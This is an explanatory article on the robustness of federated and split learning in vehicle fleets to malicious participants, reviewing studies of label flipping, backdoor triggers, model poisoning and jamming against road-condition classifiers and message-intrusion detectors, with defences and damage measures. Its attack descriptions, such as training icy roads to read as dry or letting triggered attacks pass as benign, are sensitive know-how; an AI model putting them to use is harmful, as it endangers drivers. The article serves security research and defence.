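# Robustness of split and federated learning to malicious participants in intelligent transportation systems

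## How vehicles train a model together

An intelligent transportation system (ITS) consists of vehicles, roadside units and servers that exchange data to manage traffic and support driving. Many of its functions rely on machine-learning models, and vehicles collect much of the data used to train them. Federated learning, split learning and several hybrids let vehicles train a shared model without sharing their raw data. Because every participant contributes to the model and nobody else can inspect the data behind a contribution, a dishonest or hacked vehicle can try to corrupt the model for the whole fleet.

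### What the models learn, and why the data stay on board

*A Survey on Federated Learning in Intelligent Transportation Systems* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) lists predicting traffic flow and recognising signs, obstacles and pedestrians among the main uses of learning in transport. Another use is recognising the condition of the road surface. A car that recognises standing water from its camera image can slow down and adjust its traction control before the wheels reach the puddle. Vehicles also broadcast their position and speed to one another, and a classifier can learn to flag false broadcasts. Intrusion detectors learn from network traffic to recognise attacks on a vehicle's communications, but a high detection score does not show that nobody tampered with the detector's own training.

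A single vehicle meets mostly one kind of road and weather, so a model trained only on its images would be skewed. *FedTrident* (Liu and Papadimitratos, 2026) gives three reasons against correcting this by sending all vehicles' images to one data centre: privacy laws in Europe, the United States and China restrict the collection of such data, the server carries all the computation while on-board processors sit idle, and raw images take bandwidth. Road photographs can also reveal where they were taken. *Safeguarding Federated Learning-based Road Condition Classification* (Liu and Papadimitratos, 2025) cites GeoSpy, a tool that can predict a photo's location within seconds. Zhang and colleagues note that organisations cannot freely share their data either, such as a taxi company that has its customers' trajectories and a government that has road data.

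Ten vehicles might, for example, train a road-surface classifier together. The classifier sorts colour images of 224 by 224 pixels into six classes, which Liu and Papadimitratos order by danger: dry, wet, water, fresh snow, melted snow and ice. They use ResNet-18, a common image classifier that is small by current standards and takes up 21.32 MB in their experiments. Their training set holds 58,800 images, so each vehicle gets 5,880 if the ten share them equally. The vehicles supply both the images and the labels, which come from driver feedback or annotation tools.

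### Federated learning

McMahan, Moore and colleagues at Google introduced federated learning for mobile phones in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (2016). Each client (a participant in training, here a vehicle) trains a full copy of the model, and a server averages the results.

A round begins when the server sends the current model, $w_t$, to the vehicles it has picked. Each vehicle divides its images into small batches $b$ and, for each batch, takes a step that lowers the loss $\ell$, a number that grows as the model's answers depart from the labels:

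$$w \leftarrow w - \eta \, \nabla \ell(w; b)$$

Here $\nabla \ell$ is the gradient, the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and $\eta$ is the learning rate, which sets the length of the step. After one or more passes over its images, vehicle $k$ returns its model $w^k_{t+1}$. The difference between what it received and what it returns is its update. The server then forms the average

$$w_{t+1} = \sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}\, w^k_{t+1}$$

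where $n_k$ is the number of images on vehicle $k$ and $n$ is the total over the vehicles in the round. The next round starts from $w_{t+1}$.

With the settings of Liu and Papadimitratos, ten vehicles train for 60 rounds. In each round, every vehicle makes three passes over its data in batches of 64, for a total of 276 steps. It also downloads 21.32 MB and uploads the same amount. No images or labels cross the network.

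If every vehicle took a single training step on all its data at once, the average of their ten networks would match the network that one computer would get by taking a single step on all 58,800 images. This no longer holds after hundreds of local steps, so the evidence that averaging works is experimental. McMahan and colleagues trained pairs of digit classifiers on separate sets of 600 images. The average of the two performed badly when they had started from different random weights, but it did better on the full training set than either classifier when they had started from the same weights. Federated learning meets this condition by giving all vehicles the same starting model in every round.

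The method does not necessarily save bandwidth. In this example, if all ten vehicles join all 60 rounds, each exchanges about 2.6 GB, while uploading its 5,880 images uncompressed would take less than 0.9 GB. Full-resolution images or continuous video would change this comparison. For a fixed set of small images, though, the method's advantages are privacy and the use of on-board processors.

Vehicles collect different kinds and amounts of data. A car in the mountains encounters mostly snow, while one on a dry coast encounters almost none. Data are called IID (independent and identically distributed) when every client draws from the same distribution, and non-IID otherwise. According to McMahan and colleagues, when data are non-IID, the loss on one client's data can be an arbitrarily bad estimate of the loss over all clients' data. Researchers usually simulate non-IID data by drawing each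 vehicle's mix of classes from a Dirichlet distribution, where a smaller parameter $\alpha$ makes the mixes more uneven. Liu and Papadimitratos set $\alpha$ to 1.0. Non-IID data matter for security because an honest vehicle that has encountered only ice sends an update unlike the others, and a defence that detects unusual updates may misclassify that vehicle as an attacker.

Averaging does not protect the model from a malicious vehicle. If nine vehicles return 0.5 for one of the network's parameters and a tenth returns 10.5, the average is 1.5, three times the honest value. A vehicle can also gain influence through the weights $n_k/n$ by overstating its number of images, which the server cannot check because it never sees them. A vehicle that claims 52,920 images instead of 5,880 gets half of the total weight. Liu and Papadimitratos therefore drop the weighting in *FedTrident* and count every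 accepted vehicle equally.

Distributed federated learning uses no server. Vehicles exchange models directly with others in range and average the models they receive. The survey *Unlocking distributed intelligence* (Naseh, Bozorgchenani and colleagues, 2026) reports that such peer-to-peer schemes remove the single point of failure but make convergence and consistency harder to achieve. Unless the protocol prevents it, a malicious vehicle can also send different models to different neighbours.

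### Split learning

Under federated learning, every vehicle must train the complete network. *Distributed learning of deep neural network over multiple agents* (Gupta and Raskar, 2018) divides the network instead. The client holds the layers up to a chosen point, called the cut layer, and the server holds the rest. *Unified Distributed Machine Learning for 6G Intelligent Transportation Systems* (2025) describes a vehicular version in which a roadside unit can act as the server. If the ten vehicles cut ResNet-18 after its first group of residual blocks, each vehicle trains about 1.4% of the parameters.

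Clients take turns. When the turn comes to vehicle 3, training runs as follows:

1. Vehicle 3 obtains the current outer part of the model from vehicle 2, which trained last, either directly or through a server that stores the encrypted weights.
2. It runs a batch of images $x$ through its layers and sends the outputs of the cut layer, the activations $H = f_C(x)$, to the roadside unit together with the labels $y$. (Many papers call the activations "smashed data".)
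3. The roadside unit runs $H$ through its own layers to get predictions $\hat{y} = f_S(H)$, computes the loss $\ell(\hat{y}, y)$ and works backwards, updating its layers on the way, until it has the gradient of the loss with respect to the activations, $\partial \ell / \partial H$.
4. It sends that gradient to vehicle 3, which finishes the backward pass through its own layers and updates them.
5. After its last batch, vehicle 3 makes its part available to vehicle 4.

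Computing the gradient in two places gives the same result as computing it in one, because of the chain rule. Gupta and Raskar conclude that the procedure produces the same model a single machine would have produced from the same data in the same order and with the same initial weights. Federated averaging does not guarantee this. However, the procedure is slow because nine of the ten vehicles wait while one trains.

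Split learning lacks federated learning's averaging step, in which nine honest contributions dilute a bad one. If vehicle 3 is malicious, its changes go straight into the only copy of the model, and vehicle 4 starts from there. *ZORRO* (2025), a defence for split learning, has each client discard a suspect model before passing the rest on, because a poisoned one could compromise the clients that follow. Honest vehicles that train after the attacker may undo part of the harm, but experiments are needed to determine which effect is larger.

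Split learning cuts computation on the vehicle sharply. It does not always cut traffic, although *Unified Distributed Machine Learning for 6G Intelligent Transportation Systems* lists lower communication cost among its advantages. Thapa, Chamikara and colleagues (2020), in *SplitFed*, give the traffic per client, for one pass over the data, as

$$\text{federated: } 2|W| \qquad\qquad \text{split: } \frac{2p}{K}\,q + 2\beta|W|$$

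where $|W|$ is the size of the model, $p$ the number of examples in total, $K$ the number of clients, $q$ the size of the activations for one example and $\beta$ the client's share of the parameters. With the cut described above, ResNet-18 produces 200,704 activation values per image, or about 0.4 MB at two bytes each, which is more than the uncompressed image. A vehicle with 5,880 images thus sends some 2.4 GB in a single pass and receives as much in gradients, against 43 MB in total for a federated round. Split learning would be the cheaper of the two only if each vehicle brought fewer than about fifty images. A later cut shrinks the activations but leaves more of the network on the vehicle.

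Measurements in *Split learning for health* (Vepakomma, Swedish and colleagues, 2018) support this. On a fixed data set, split learning transferred 6 GB per client against 3 GB for federated learning when 100 clients shared the data, and 1.2 GB against 2.4 GB when 500 did. Split learning required far less computation per client in both cases, with 0.15 trillion operations against 29.4 trillion in a comparison with 100 clients.

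#### The U-shaped form

In the two-part form, the server has access to the labels. A U-shaped form keeps them on the vehicle, which holds the first few and last few layers of the network, while the roadside unit acts as the server and holds the middle layers. In the training step described in *Split Without a Leak* (2023), the vehicle sends its activations to the server, which runs them through the middle layers and returns the outputs. The vehicle then completes the prediction and compares it with the labels. It computes the gradient for the last layers and sends it to the server, which updates the middle layers and returns a gradient for the first ones.

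Vepakomma and colleagues proposed the U-shaped form for hospitals, where a label may be a patient's diagnosis. A label such as "wet road" is less sensitive, so a road-surface classifier gains less privacy from this form. The form also affects security. In the two-part form, the roadside unit computes the loss, and a vehicle can influence the server's layers only through the activations and labels it sends. In the U-shaped form, the vehicle computes the loss and sends the server a gradient to apply, and the server has no labels to check it against.

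### SplitFed

Thapa and colleagues designed SplitFed so that vehicles don't have to wait their turn. All ten train at once, each with its own copy of the outer part. A main server holds the inner layers, and a fed server, which needs little computing power, only averages the outer parts.

Every vehicle runs its images through its layers and sends activations and labels to the main server. The main server processes each vehicle's activations separately and returns the matching gradient to each. It then updates its own layers with the weighted average of the gradients it has computed:

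$$W^S_{t+1} = W^S_t - \eta \sum_k \frac{n_k}{n} \nabla \ell_k$$

Meanwhile each vehicle finishes the backward pass, updates its outer part $W^C_k$ and sends it to the fed server, which averages just as in federated learning and gives the result to everyone:

$$W^C_{t+1} = \sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}\, W^C_k$$

Thapa and colleagues call this variant V1. In V2, the main server keeps a single copy of its layers and updates it with each vehicle's activations in turn, in random order, so only the vehicles' layers are averaged. A three-part version is also possible, and it keeps the labels on the vehicle, as in the U-shaped form.

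Some descriptions of this hybrid in the vehicular literature differ from the original. The survey by Naseh and colleagues and *Unified Distributed Machine Learning for 6G Intelligent Transportation Systems* both give a formula where the server averages the activations, $\frac{1}{N}\sum_i H_i$, and trains on the mean. By contrast, the server never mixes activations from different vehicles in the original by Thapa and colleagues, or in the account of V1 in *Comparison of Privacy-Preserving Distributed Deep Learning Methods in Healthcare* (2020). It is hard to see how the averaged version would train a classifier, because the mean of activations from a dry road and an icy one has no label of its own. The SplitFed entries in the table below follow the original.

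In SplitFed, each vehicle receives only the averaged model, never another vehicle's model. *Security Analysis of SplitFed Learning* (2022) treats this as a defining difference from split learning. However, a malicious vehicle has two channels available at once, because it sends its activations and labels to the main server and its outer part of the model to the fed server. When different operators run the two servers, neither operator sees both channels.

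### Where transfer learning fits

Transfer learning is a way to reuse a model and involves no protocol for joint training, though it often appears beside these three schemes. A developer first trains a network on a large source data set. Somebody else then continues training the resulting weights on a smaller set from the target task or place. For example, a city in the far north could adapt the road-surface classifier with a few hundred local images of ice. One computer can do this alone, without other participants who might be malicious. The risks are then bad local data and a corrupted source model.

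Transfer learning can be combined with federated and split learning. *FSL-TM* (Aggarwal, Khullar and Goyal, 2026) describes federated transfer learning, in which clients refine a pre-trained model together. Its example is pothole detection that starts with road sensors in Europe and is then transferred to cameras in India. *Enabling Intelligent Vehicular Networks Through Distributed Learning* (Naseh, Shinde and Tarchi, 2023) starts a hybrid of federated and split learning from a pre-trained network so that training converges sooner. When vehicles refine the model together, the system again has every weakness of the joint training protocol.

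### What a malicious vehicle can corrupt

Most of this research assumes that the attacker is an ordinary client. *FedTrident* assumes either a registered vehicle with valid credentials and altered software, or an honest vehicle that malware has taken over. A malicious server could also hide a backdoor in its own layers or in the gradients it returns. *A Taxonomy of Attacks and Defenses in Split Learning* (2025) treats this threat as a separate class.

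Data poisoning means corrupting the training data or labels so that the trained model makes mistakes. Its simplest form is label flipping, in which the attacker relabels its images of one class as another, say "water" as "dry", but leaves the images unchanged and follows the protocol. Label flipping requires no knowledge of machine learning and almost no computing power. It is also hard to detect from outside, because the server receives the result of correctly run training on false labels. In two-part split learning, the attacker can leave its stored data unchanged and alter the labels in its message to the server, an attack simulated in *Pigeon-SL* (2025), another defence for split learning. Attackers can also keep the labels correct and subtly alter the images, which *Oops!... They Stole it Again* (2025) lists as clean-label poisoning.

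A backdoor is a hidden rule that makes the model give the attacker's chosen answer when a trigger appears in the input. An attacker might add a small yellow square to some of its images of ice and label those images "dry". The trained model would classify ordinary ice correctly, and so pass an ordinary test, but would classify any icy road as dry when the square is in view. Planting this backdoor takes more effort than flipping labels because the attacker must also edit images.

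In model poisoning, the attacker alters the values it sends rather than its data. Under federated learning, these values are the parameters of the full model, as with the vehicle that returned 10.5 when the others returned 0.5. Under split learning, they are activations and, in the U-shaped form, gradients. The simulated attacker in *Pigeon-SL* keeps a tenth of each true activation vector and replaces the rest with random noise, scaled to the length of the original so that its size does not reveal the attack. This noise degrades the model in general, whereas flipping "water" to "dry" aims to cause one dangerous mistake and leaves most other answers intact.

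The table shows what one vehicle can corrupt directly in each scheme. "Partial update" means the outer part of the model that a client submits for averaging, and "returned gradients" means the gradients a client sends to the server.

| Scheme | Labels | Inputs | Full update | Partial update | Activations | Returned gradients | Model handed to the next vehicle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federated learning | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No | No | No, others receive only the average |
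| Distributed federated learning | Yes | Yes | Yes, sent straight to vehicles in range | No | No | No | No fixed order, but neighbours receive the full model |
| Split learning, two-part | Yes, also in the message to the server | Yes | No | No | Yes | No, the server computes them | Yes, the outer part |
| Split learning, U-shaped | Yes, unseen by the server | Yes | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes, both outer parts |
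| SplitFed, two-part | Yes, also in the message to the server | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | No, the server computes them | No, others receive only the average |
| SplitFed, three-part | Yes, unseen by the server | Yes | No | Yes, both outer parts | Yes | Yes | No, others receive only the average |
| Transfer learning on one vehicle | Own copy only | Own copy only | No | No | No | No | No, unless others reuse the model |

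## Defining the attack and measuring the damage

Two experiments that each poison a third of a fleet can reach opposite conclusions if the attackers have different goals or the experimenters count different errors. Published results on vehicles diverge in this way, so a damage figure means little unless the reader knows who attacked and what the experimenters measured.

### Specifying the attacker

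An attack specification states how vehicles become malicious, how many do so, what they know, what they can alter and what they aim to achieve. In *FedTrident*, Liu and Papadimitratos assume that attackers hold valid credentials, whether they joined with altered software or were infected with malware later. Each vehicle authenticates itself with pseudonym certificates, which last minutes to hours and do not reveal its long-term identity. The certificates keep out vehicles without credentials and let the server attribute every update to one participant, but they do not show that the labels used to compute an update are correct.

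An attacker may be malicious from the start or become malicious during training. A car that malware takes over in round 40 may have a long record of honest updates, which would raise its score under a defence that rates vehicles by past behaviour. Liu and Papadimitratos mostly test the first case, which is simpler.

Most specifications also cap the attackers' share at just under half. *Autonomous Cyber Defense in Connected Vehicles* (2026) proposes a design for protecting vehicle communications in which a server discards updates that differ greatly from the majority. The paper lists the design's reliance on an honest majority as its residual risk, since the method guarantees nothing once attackers exceed the share it can tolerate.

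Even when most vehicles in a fleet are honest, attackers can outnumber honest vehicles in some training rounds. Suppose 30 of 100 vehicles are malicious and the server draws 20 at random for each round. It draws six attackers on average, but in about 0.8% of rounds it draws more than ten, which is a majority. Over 60 rounds, the chance that this happens at least once is about 40%.

To control 30 per cent of a fleet of 100,000 cars, an attacker would need to compromise 30,000 of them. A software flaw common to one manufacturer's vehicles might make that possible, but altering cars one at a time would not.

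Attackers' knowledge matters most when they compute the values they send. *On Evaluating the Poisoning Robustness of Federated Learning under Local Differential Privacy* (2025), a study of clients that add noise to their reports to protect privacy, distinguishes three levels of knowledge. With global knowledge, the attacker knows how many honest clients there are and what each one uploads. With partial knowledge, it knows only the number of honest clients, and with local knowledge, it knows neither. An attacker with local knowledge cannot estimate how much it raises the whole system's loss, so it uses the loss on the clients it controls.

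Label flipping needs none of this information. The attackers in *FedTrident* cannot compromise the server or influence which vehicles it picks. In their 2025 paper on road-condition classification, Liu and Papadimitratos add that each attacker sees only its own images and cannot compromise the honest cars taking part in training. All attackers agree on which class to relabel and what label to give it, so they act as a group even though none adjusts its update based on the others'.

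An attacker may want the model to fail generally or to make one dangerous error. Liu and Papadimitratos consider general failure the lesser threat because an operator would probably notice a bad model before deploying it. The direction of a single error matters. Mistaking ice for dry road endangers the people in the car, while mistaking dry road for ice makes traffic slow down or pull over. All of Liu and Papadimitratos's experiments concern the first direction.

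For a model that detects malicious messages, the corresponding error is a missed attack. The compromised vehicles in *Autonomous Cyber Defense in Connected Vehicles* try to cause this error. The attacker in *Clean-label Poisoning Attack and Defense Game for Federated Learning in Vehicular Networks* (2026) poisons a detector of anomalous vehicle messages without changing any labels, and weighs the attack's success against the resources it requires.

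### Measures of damage

The measures start from a table of counts, in which $n_{ij}$ is the number of test images that belong to class $i$ and that the model assigns to class $j$. The test images keep their correct labels. If the attacker relabels the source class $s$ as the target class $t$, the three basic measures are

$$\text{overall accuracy} = \frac{\sum_i n_{ii}}{\sum_{i,j} n_{ij}} \qquad \text{source recall} = \frac{n_{ss}}{\sum_j n_{sj}} \qquad \text{attack success rate} = \frac{n_{st}}{\sum_j n_{sj}}$$

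If "water" is the source class and "dry" the target, source recall is the share of water images that the model classifies correctly, and the attack success rate is the share it classifies as dry. Both are shares of the same images, so they add up to at most 100%, and any remainder is other errors, such as water classified as wet. The attack success rate is rarely zero even without an attacker, since a model trained without one also misclassifies some water as dry. Only the increase above that baseline can be attributed to the attacker.

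To measure a backdoor, the tester must add the trigger to test inputs. Backdoor accuracy is the share of these inputs for which the model gives the attacker's chosen answer.

Overall accuracy has another weakness on the road: it treats all errors alike. Reading ice as dry costs as much as reading melted snow as ice. Liu and Papadimitratos therefore proposed a safety-weighted accuracy, first in the 2025 paper and then in *FedTrident*. They put the classes in order of danger and give each test image a weight that grows with the distance between the true class and the predicted one:

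$$\text{safety-weighted accuracy} = \frac{\sum_i n_{ii}}{\sum_{i,j} d_{ij}\, n_{ij}}, \qquad d_{ij} = \left(\frac{e}{2}\right)^{|i-j|}$$

$e$ is Euler's number, about 2.718. The weight is 1 for a correct answer, 1.36 for an error of one class, 1.85 for two classes and 4.64 for five.

A model that makes 100 errors on a test set with 100 images in each of the six friction classes (dry, wet, water, fresh snow, melted snow and ice) has an ordinary accuracy of 500 out of 600, or 83.3%, whichever classes it confuses. If every error is one class away from the correct class, the weighted score is $500/(500 + 100 \times 1.36) = 0.786$. If the model classifies all the ice images as dry, the score is $500/(500 + 100 \times 4.64) = 0.519$.

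| The 100 errors | Ordinary accuracy | Safety-weighted accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| All one class away | 83.3% | 0.786 |
| All water read as dry | 83.3% | 0.730 |
| All ice read as dry | 83.3% | 0.519 |
| All dry road read as ice | 83.3% | 0.519 |

Liu and Papadimitratos designed the score to capture underestimated danger, but $|i-j|$ is the same in both directions, so needless caution on a dry road gets the same score as full speed on ice, as the last two rows show. The formula also treats every step between neighbouring classes as equal, though nobody has shown that the step from dry to wet adds as much risk as the step from melted snow to ice. The score is useful for ranking models that make different kinds of error, but it does not estimate accidents.

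### Road-condition classifiers without a defence

The experiments in *FedTrident* use images from the Road Surface Classification Dataset, which contains one million images from cameras on real vehicles. Liu and Papadimitratos divide the training images unevenly among 100 simulated vehicles, 30 of which are malicious. In each of 60 training rounds, the server picks 20 vehicles at random, so each vehicle takes part in 12 rounds on average.

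The models learn three main tasks, which are to classify the road's friction (the six classes), material (asphalt, concrete, mud or gravel) and unevenness (smooth, slightly uneven or severely uneven). The attackers relabel water as dry, gravel as asphalt, and severely uneven road as smooth. The table gives results for federated averaging with no defence. Each cell shows the percentage without an attack, then the percentage with one.

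| Task and network | Source recall | Attack success rate | Overall accuracy | Safety-weighted accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friction, ResNet-18 | 72.28 → 44.88 | 5.84 → 30.85 | 85.26 → 72.83 | 75.27 → 63.23 |
| Material, ResNet-18 | 82.24 → 35.49 | 3.07 → 44.13 | 80.36 → 70.17 | 71.84 → 62.19 |
| Unevenness, ResNet-18 | 67.90 → 46.74 | 9.93 → 50.34 | 74.65 → 69.14 | 66.65 → 60.49 |
| Friction, EfficientNet-B1 | 75.68 → 38.12 | 3.40 → 32.96 | 86.08 → 80.48 | 74.18 → 68.44 |

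The first row's figures under attack may be a copying error. The same three values (44.88, 30.85 and 72.83) also appear for another network, DeiT-Tiny, on the material task, and two separate experiments are very unlikely to agree to two decimals on three measures. Both entries also appear in *DEFEND* (Liu and Papadimitratos, 2025), an earlier paper with the same 100-vehicle setup. If the figures are correct, ResNet-18 misclassified 6 in 100 flooded roads as dry without the attack and 31 in 100 under it.

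The friction entry is more likely to be the mistake. Nearly all other recall and attack-success figures for friction are multiples of 0.04, as they would be if the test set held 2,500 images of water. The figure 30.85 is not a multiple of 0.04, but it is consistent with 3,750 images of gravel, which is a quarter of the material test set.

The unevenness row has a similar problem. Its three basic figures under attack are identical to those in the 2025 paper, which simulated 40 vehicles instead of 100. The material row is therefore the only ResNet-18 row without a visible flaw, and it has the largest fall in recall.

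The EfficientNet-B1 row is better evidence on friction, since Liu and Papadimitratos repeat its recall and attack-success figures when discussing how data vary between vehicles. The model's recall for water fell by half, and the attack success rate rose almost tenfold. The general finding does not depend on any one row, since across six networks and three tasks the attack on average cut source recall by 43 percentage points and raised attack success by 36.

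Overall accuracy fell by less than 10 points on average, and safety-weighted accuracy fell by almost exactly 10, so the weighting barely made the attack more visible in these experiments. Both scores average over all classes, including those the attackers did not target.

Overall accuracy dilutes the damage more as the number of classes grows. *FedTrident* also includes a combined task with 27 classes, in which the attackers relabel wet mud as dry, smooth asphalt. ResNet-18's recall for wet mud fell from 73% to 42%, and it classified 30% of wet mud as dry, smooth asphalt, up from 0.17%. Its overall accuracy fell only from 60.64% to 59.49%, a change that an operator watching only that number would probably attribute to chance.

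The damage depends heavily on the attackers' share of the fleet. In *DEFEND*, the attack success rate on friction for EfficientNet-B1 without a defense rose from 10.8% when a fifth of the vehicles were malicious to 73% when half were. The damage also depends on how the data are distributed across vehicles. In *FedTrident*, with 30 attackers, the attack success rate was 18.5% and source recall was 60.3% when all vehicles drew from the same distribution. With the default uneven split, the attack success rate rose to 33.0% and source recall fell to 38.1%. Experiments that split the data evenly will therefore understate the threat to a real fleet.

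The earlier experiments with 40 vehicles support the same conclusion. Twelve of the vehicles were malicious, and the server picked eight vehicles per round. Liu and Papadimitratos averaged the results over four repetitions and found that source recall fell by 23 to 24 points on each task.

The attack success rates in that paper are harder to use. For DeiT-Tiny on friction under attack, it reports a source recall of 58.02% and an attack success rate of 49.34%, which add up to 107%. Under the definitions in *FedTrident*, the two cannot total more than 100%, even when averaged over repetitions. The 2025 paper must have calculated one of them differently or made an error, so its attack success rates should not be compared with the later ones.

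### Poisoning and jamming without a server

In distributed federated learning, no server picks participants or computes a single average, so each vehicle ends up with its own model. Researchers therefore report the average or worst test result across vehicles.

Demir, Jafari and colleagues (2025), in *Distributed Federated Learning for Vehicular Network Security*, trained detectors to find malicious messages among the safety messages that vehicles broadcast to one another. They used VeReMi Extension, a data set of simulated traffic, and studied denial-of-service attacks, in which a vehicle floods the channel with messages. Of the 100 vehicles in the network, 94 had data, with between 86 and 2,514 training messages each. A small neural network on each vehicle used 22 features of a message to classify it as benign or malicious. Repeated exchanges between neighbours spread knowledge over several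 hops.

Without an attack, vehicles that exchanged models reached 80.0% accuracy on average, compared with 68.1% for vehicles that trained alone. Exchanging models also raised the worst vehicle's accuracy from 47.2% to 70.4%.

The first of two attacks used a jammer to block radio reception at chosen vehicles, starting with those whose models were most accurate under cooperation. Average accuracy dropped to 77.6% with 20 vehicles jammed, 74.1% with 50 and 69.1% with 90. With every vehicle jammed, it fell to 68.1%, the same as when vehicles train alone. Jamming can remove the benefit of cooperation, but it does not add false information to a model.

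Poisoning can push accuracy below what vehicles would achieve without cooperating. Demir and colleagues swapped the malicious and benign labels in the training data of chosen vehicles. With every label reversed on 25 vehicles, average accuracy was 73.8%. With 47 it was 66.2%, slightly worse than with no cooperation, and with 70 it was 53.1%, close to random guessing. These averages include the poisoned vehicles' own models, so part of the drop is damage the attackers did to their own accuracy. The average over the other vehicles would be the relevant measure for honest drivers.

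The next table combines the two attacks. It gives average accuracy in per cent when the attacker reverses all labels on the poisoned vehicles.

| Poisoned vehicles | No jamming | 25 jammed | 47 jammed | 70 jammed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 73.8 | 72.3 | 70.4 | 66.5 |
| 47 | 66.2 | 48.4 | 47.2 | 47.3 |
| 70 | 53.1 | 52.8 | 56.2 | 52.6 |

With 47 vehicles poisoned, jamming another 25 lowered performance by almost 18 points. With 70 poisoned, jamming made little difference and in one case improved performance. Demir and colleagues attribute this to poisoning the vehicles with the best local detectors first, which meant that the group of 70 also included vehicles with poor detectors. Reversing the labels of a detector that is wrong more often than right can improve it, and jamming can cut a misleading model off from the rest. This explanation is plausible, but it means the joint results depend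 on which vehicles the attacker picked, so they do not support a general rule that two attacks are worse than one.

The researchers acknowledge that a real attacker would probably not know which local detectors are best. They repeated the experiment with victims chosen by what an eavesdropper could observe over the air, such as how many neighbours a vehicle has or how large a connected group it travels in. In most cases this worked at least as well, because well-connected vehicles pass their models to more of the others. With 47 victims from the largest groups, poisoning alone cut average accuracy to 61.0%, compared with 66.2% when the attacker knew which detectors were best.

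### Targeted poisoning against backdoors

Reversing labels in both directions makes the detectors fail generally. In a second study on the same messages, *Targeted Attacks and Defenses for Distributed Federated Learning in Vehicular Networks*, Demir, Erpek and colleagues (2025) gave the attacker the narrower aim of making the detectors classify malicious messages as benign. The attack success rate is the share of malicious messages misclassified this way.

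The first method was to relabel malicious training messages as benign and leave benign ones unchanged. On a single vehicle training alone, the share of missed attacks rose from 23% with no poisoning to 54% with half of the malicious messages relabelled. It reached 100% when all of them were relabelled, because the detector had no examples of an attack to learn from. In the cooperating network, the researchers relabelled all malicious messages on the vehicles that travelled in the largest groups. Detectors across the network missed an average of 56% of attacks with 25 vehicles poisoned, 70% with 47 and 84% with 70.

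The second method was a backdoor, in which the attacker changed the sender's position to (0, 0) in some malicious training messages and labelled them benign. A later message with that position would then pass as benign. The point lies inside the simulated area, so it is not implausible by itself.

On a single vehicle, tampering with 3% of the selected training messages let 83% of triggered attacks past the detector, and tampering with 10% let 94% past. At the 10% level, the detector missed 26% of ordinary attacks, compared with 27% before the tampering, so a test without the trigger would not have revealed the tampering. Simply relabelling 10% of the malicious messages raised the share of missed attacks only to 29%.

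Demir and colleagues conclude that distributed training makes vehicles more resilient to backdoors. In the network, an attacker who poisoned 10 vehicles fooled the detectors just over 20% of the time on average, and needed to poison 70 to reach 90%. When a vehicle trained alone, poisoning that one vehicle was enough to reach 90%. But this compares an average across the fleet with the result for a single vehicle that the attacker had poisoned directly.

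A fairer comparison would count the whole fleet in both cases. If 94 vehicles trained alone and an attacker planted the backdoor in 10 of them, those 10 would let through about 94% of triggered attacks and the other 84 almost none, for an average of about 11%. With 70 poisoned vehicles, the average would be about 70%. These rough estimates assume that every vehicle behaves like the one tested, but both are lower than the rates with cooperation. By this measure, exchanging models protects poisoned vehicles but exposes the rest of the fleet to the backdoor.

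The study also includes a defence that cleans the training data. Each vehicle sorts its messages into two clusters and discards those labelled benign that lie nearer the centre of the malicious cluster. Given the labels from before the attack, this method caught 78% of the poisoned messages and wrongly flagged 27% of the benign ones. To counter backdoors, the vehicle discards messages whose positions are statistical outliers. According to Demir and colleagues, the two methods improved the detection of malicious messages by 23% and 38% on average. Each vehicle cleans its own data, so the methods can help if someone else has tampered with that data, but an attacker who controls the vehicle's software would skip the cleaning.

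### A study that found robustness

Lam, Cho and colleagues reported a more reassuring result in *Federated Learning-based Intrusion Detection System for Internet of Autonomous Vehicles*, presented at the MobiSec conference in December 2025. They trained intrusion detectors on recordings from real vehicles and found them robust to poisoned clients, even though the server used plain federated averaging with no defence.

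The recordings come from the CAN bus, the internal network that connects a car's control units. Lam and colleagues used two data sets, Car-Hacking and CAN-MIRGU, and reduced the labels to "attack" and "benign". For Car-Hacking, they divided 400,000 messages among 100 clients. Training ran for five rounds, each with 10 randomly chosen clients. In 25 poisoned settings, between 20 and 100 clients flipped between 20% and 100% of their labels. They trained and tested every setting 100 times.

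With clean data, the Car-Hacking detector was over 96% accurate. Accuracy hardly changed when 20 of the 100 clients flipped all their labels, or when all 100 flipped 20% of theirs. It stayed above 80% as long as at least 60% of the clients were honest or 60% of the labels were correct, and collapsed below that.

These results do not contradict the road-condition experiments, because Lam and colleagues tested a much milder attack. Their malicious clients flip labels in both directions. Let $p$ be the probability that a message with certain features is an attack, and $\rho$ the share of all labels that are flipped. A model that learns from the flipped labels will estimate the probability as

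$$p' = (1-\rho)\,p + \rho\,(1-p), \qquad \text{so} \qquad p' - \tfrac{1}{2} = (1-2\rho)\left(p - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)$$

As long as $\rho$ is below one half, $p'$ is above one half exactly when $p$ is. The model becomes less confident, but with enough data it gives the same answers as before. Twenty clients that flip all their labels and 100 clients that flip a fifth of theirs both produce $\rho = 0.2$, and on this reasoning neither should do much harm. The collapse should occur when $\rho$ is near one half, which is where it does occur.

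The same number of attackers does more damage when they all flip labels in the same direction. If they relabel only attacks as benign, as in the targeted experiments, the estimate becomes $p' = (1-\rho)\,p$, where $\rho$ is the share of attack messages that carry a false label. The model then raises an alarm only if $p$ exceeds $1/(2(1-\rho))$. At $\rho = 0.3$ this threshold is 0.71 instead of 0.5, so the detector also lets through messages with $p$ between 0.5 and 0.71. At $\rho = 0.5$ it never raises an alarm.

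The calculation assumes that all clients draw on the same kind of data and that averaging their models resembles training on the pooled labels. Lam and colleagues come close to meeting these assumptions because they split one pooled data set into 100 parts. The first study by Demir and colleagues does not meet them, because its vehicles differ greatly in how much data they have and each one averages only with the cars around it. Poisoned models can therefore dominate a neighbourhood even when they are a minority in the fleet, which probably helps explain why flipping in both directions did visible harm in that study with only 25 of 94 vehicles poisoned.

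Accuracy also makes the detector look better than it is. In the Car-Hacking test set, 30,184 of 40,000 messages are benign, so a detector that never raises an alarm would be 75% accurate, less than five points below the 80% reported. Lam and colleagues also report the F1 score, which combines the share of attacks caught with the share of alarms that are correct, and it changed in a similar way. Neither score separately measures missed attacks, the error an attacker would most want to cause.

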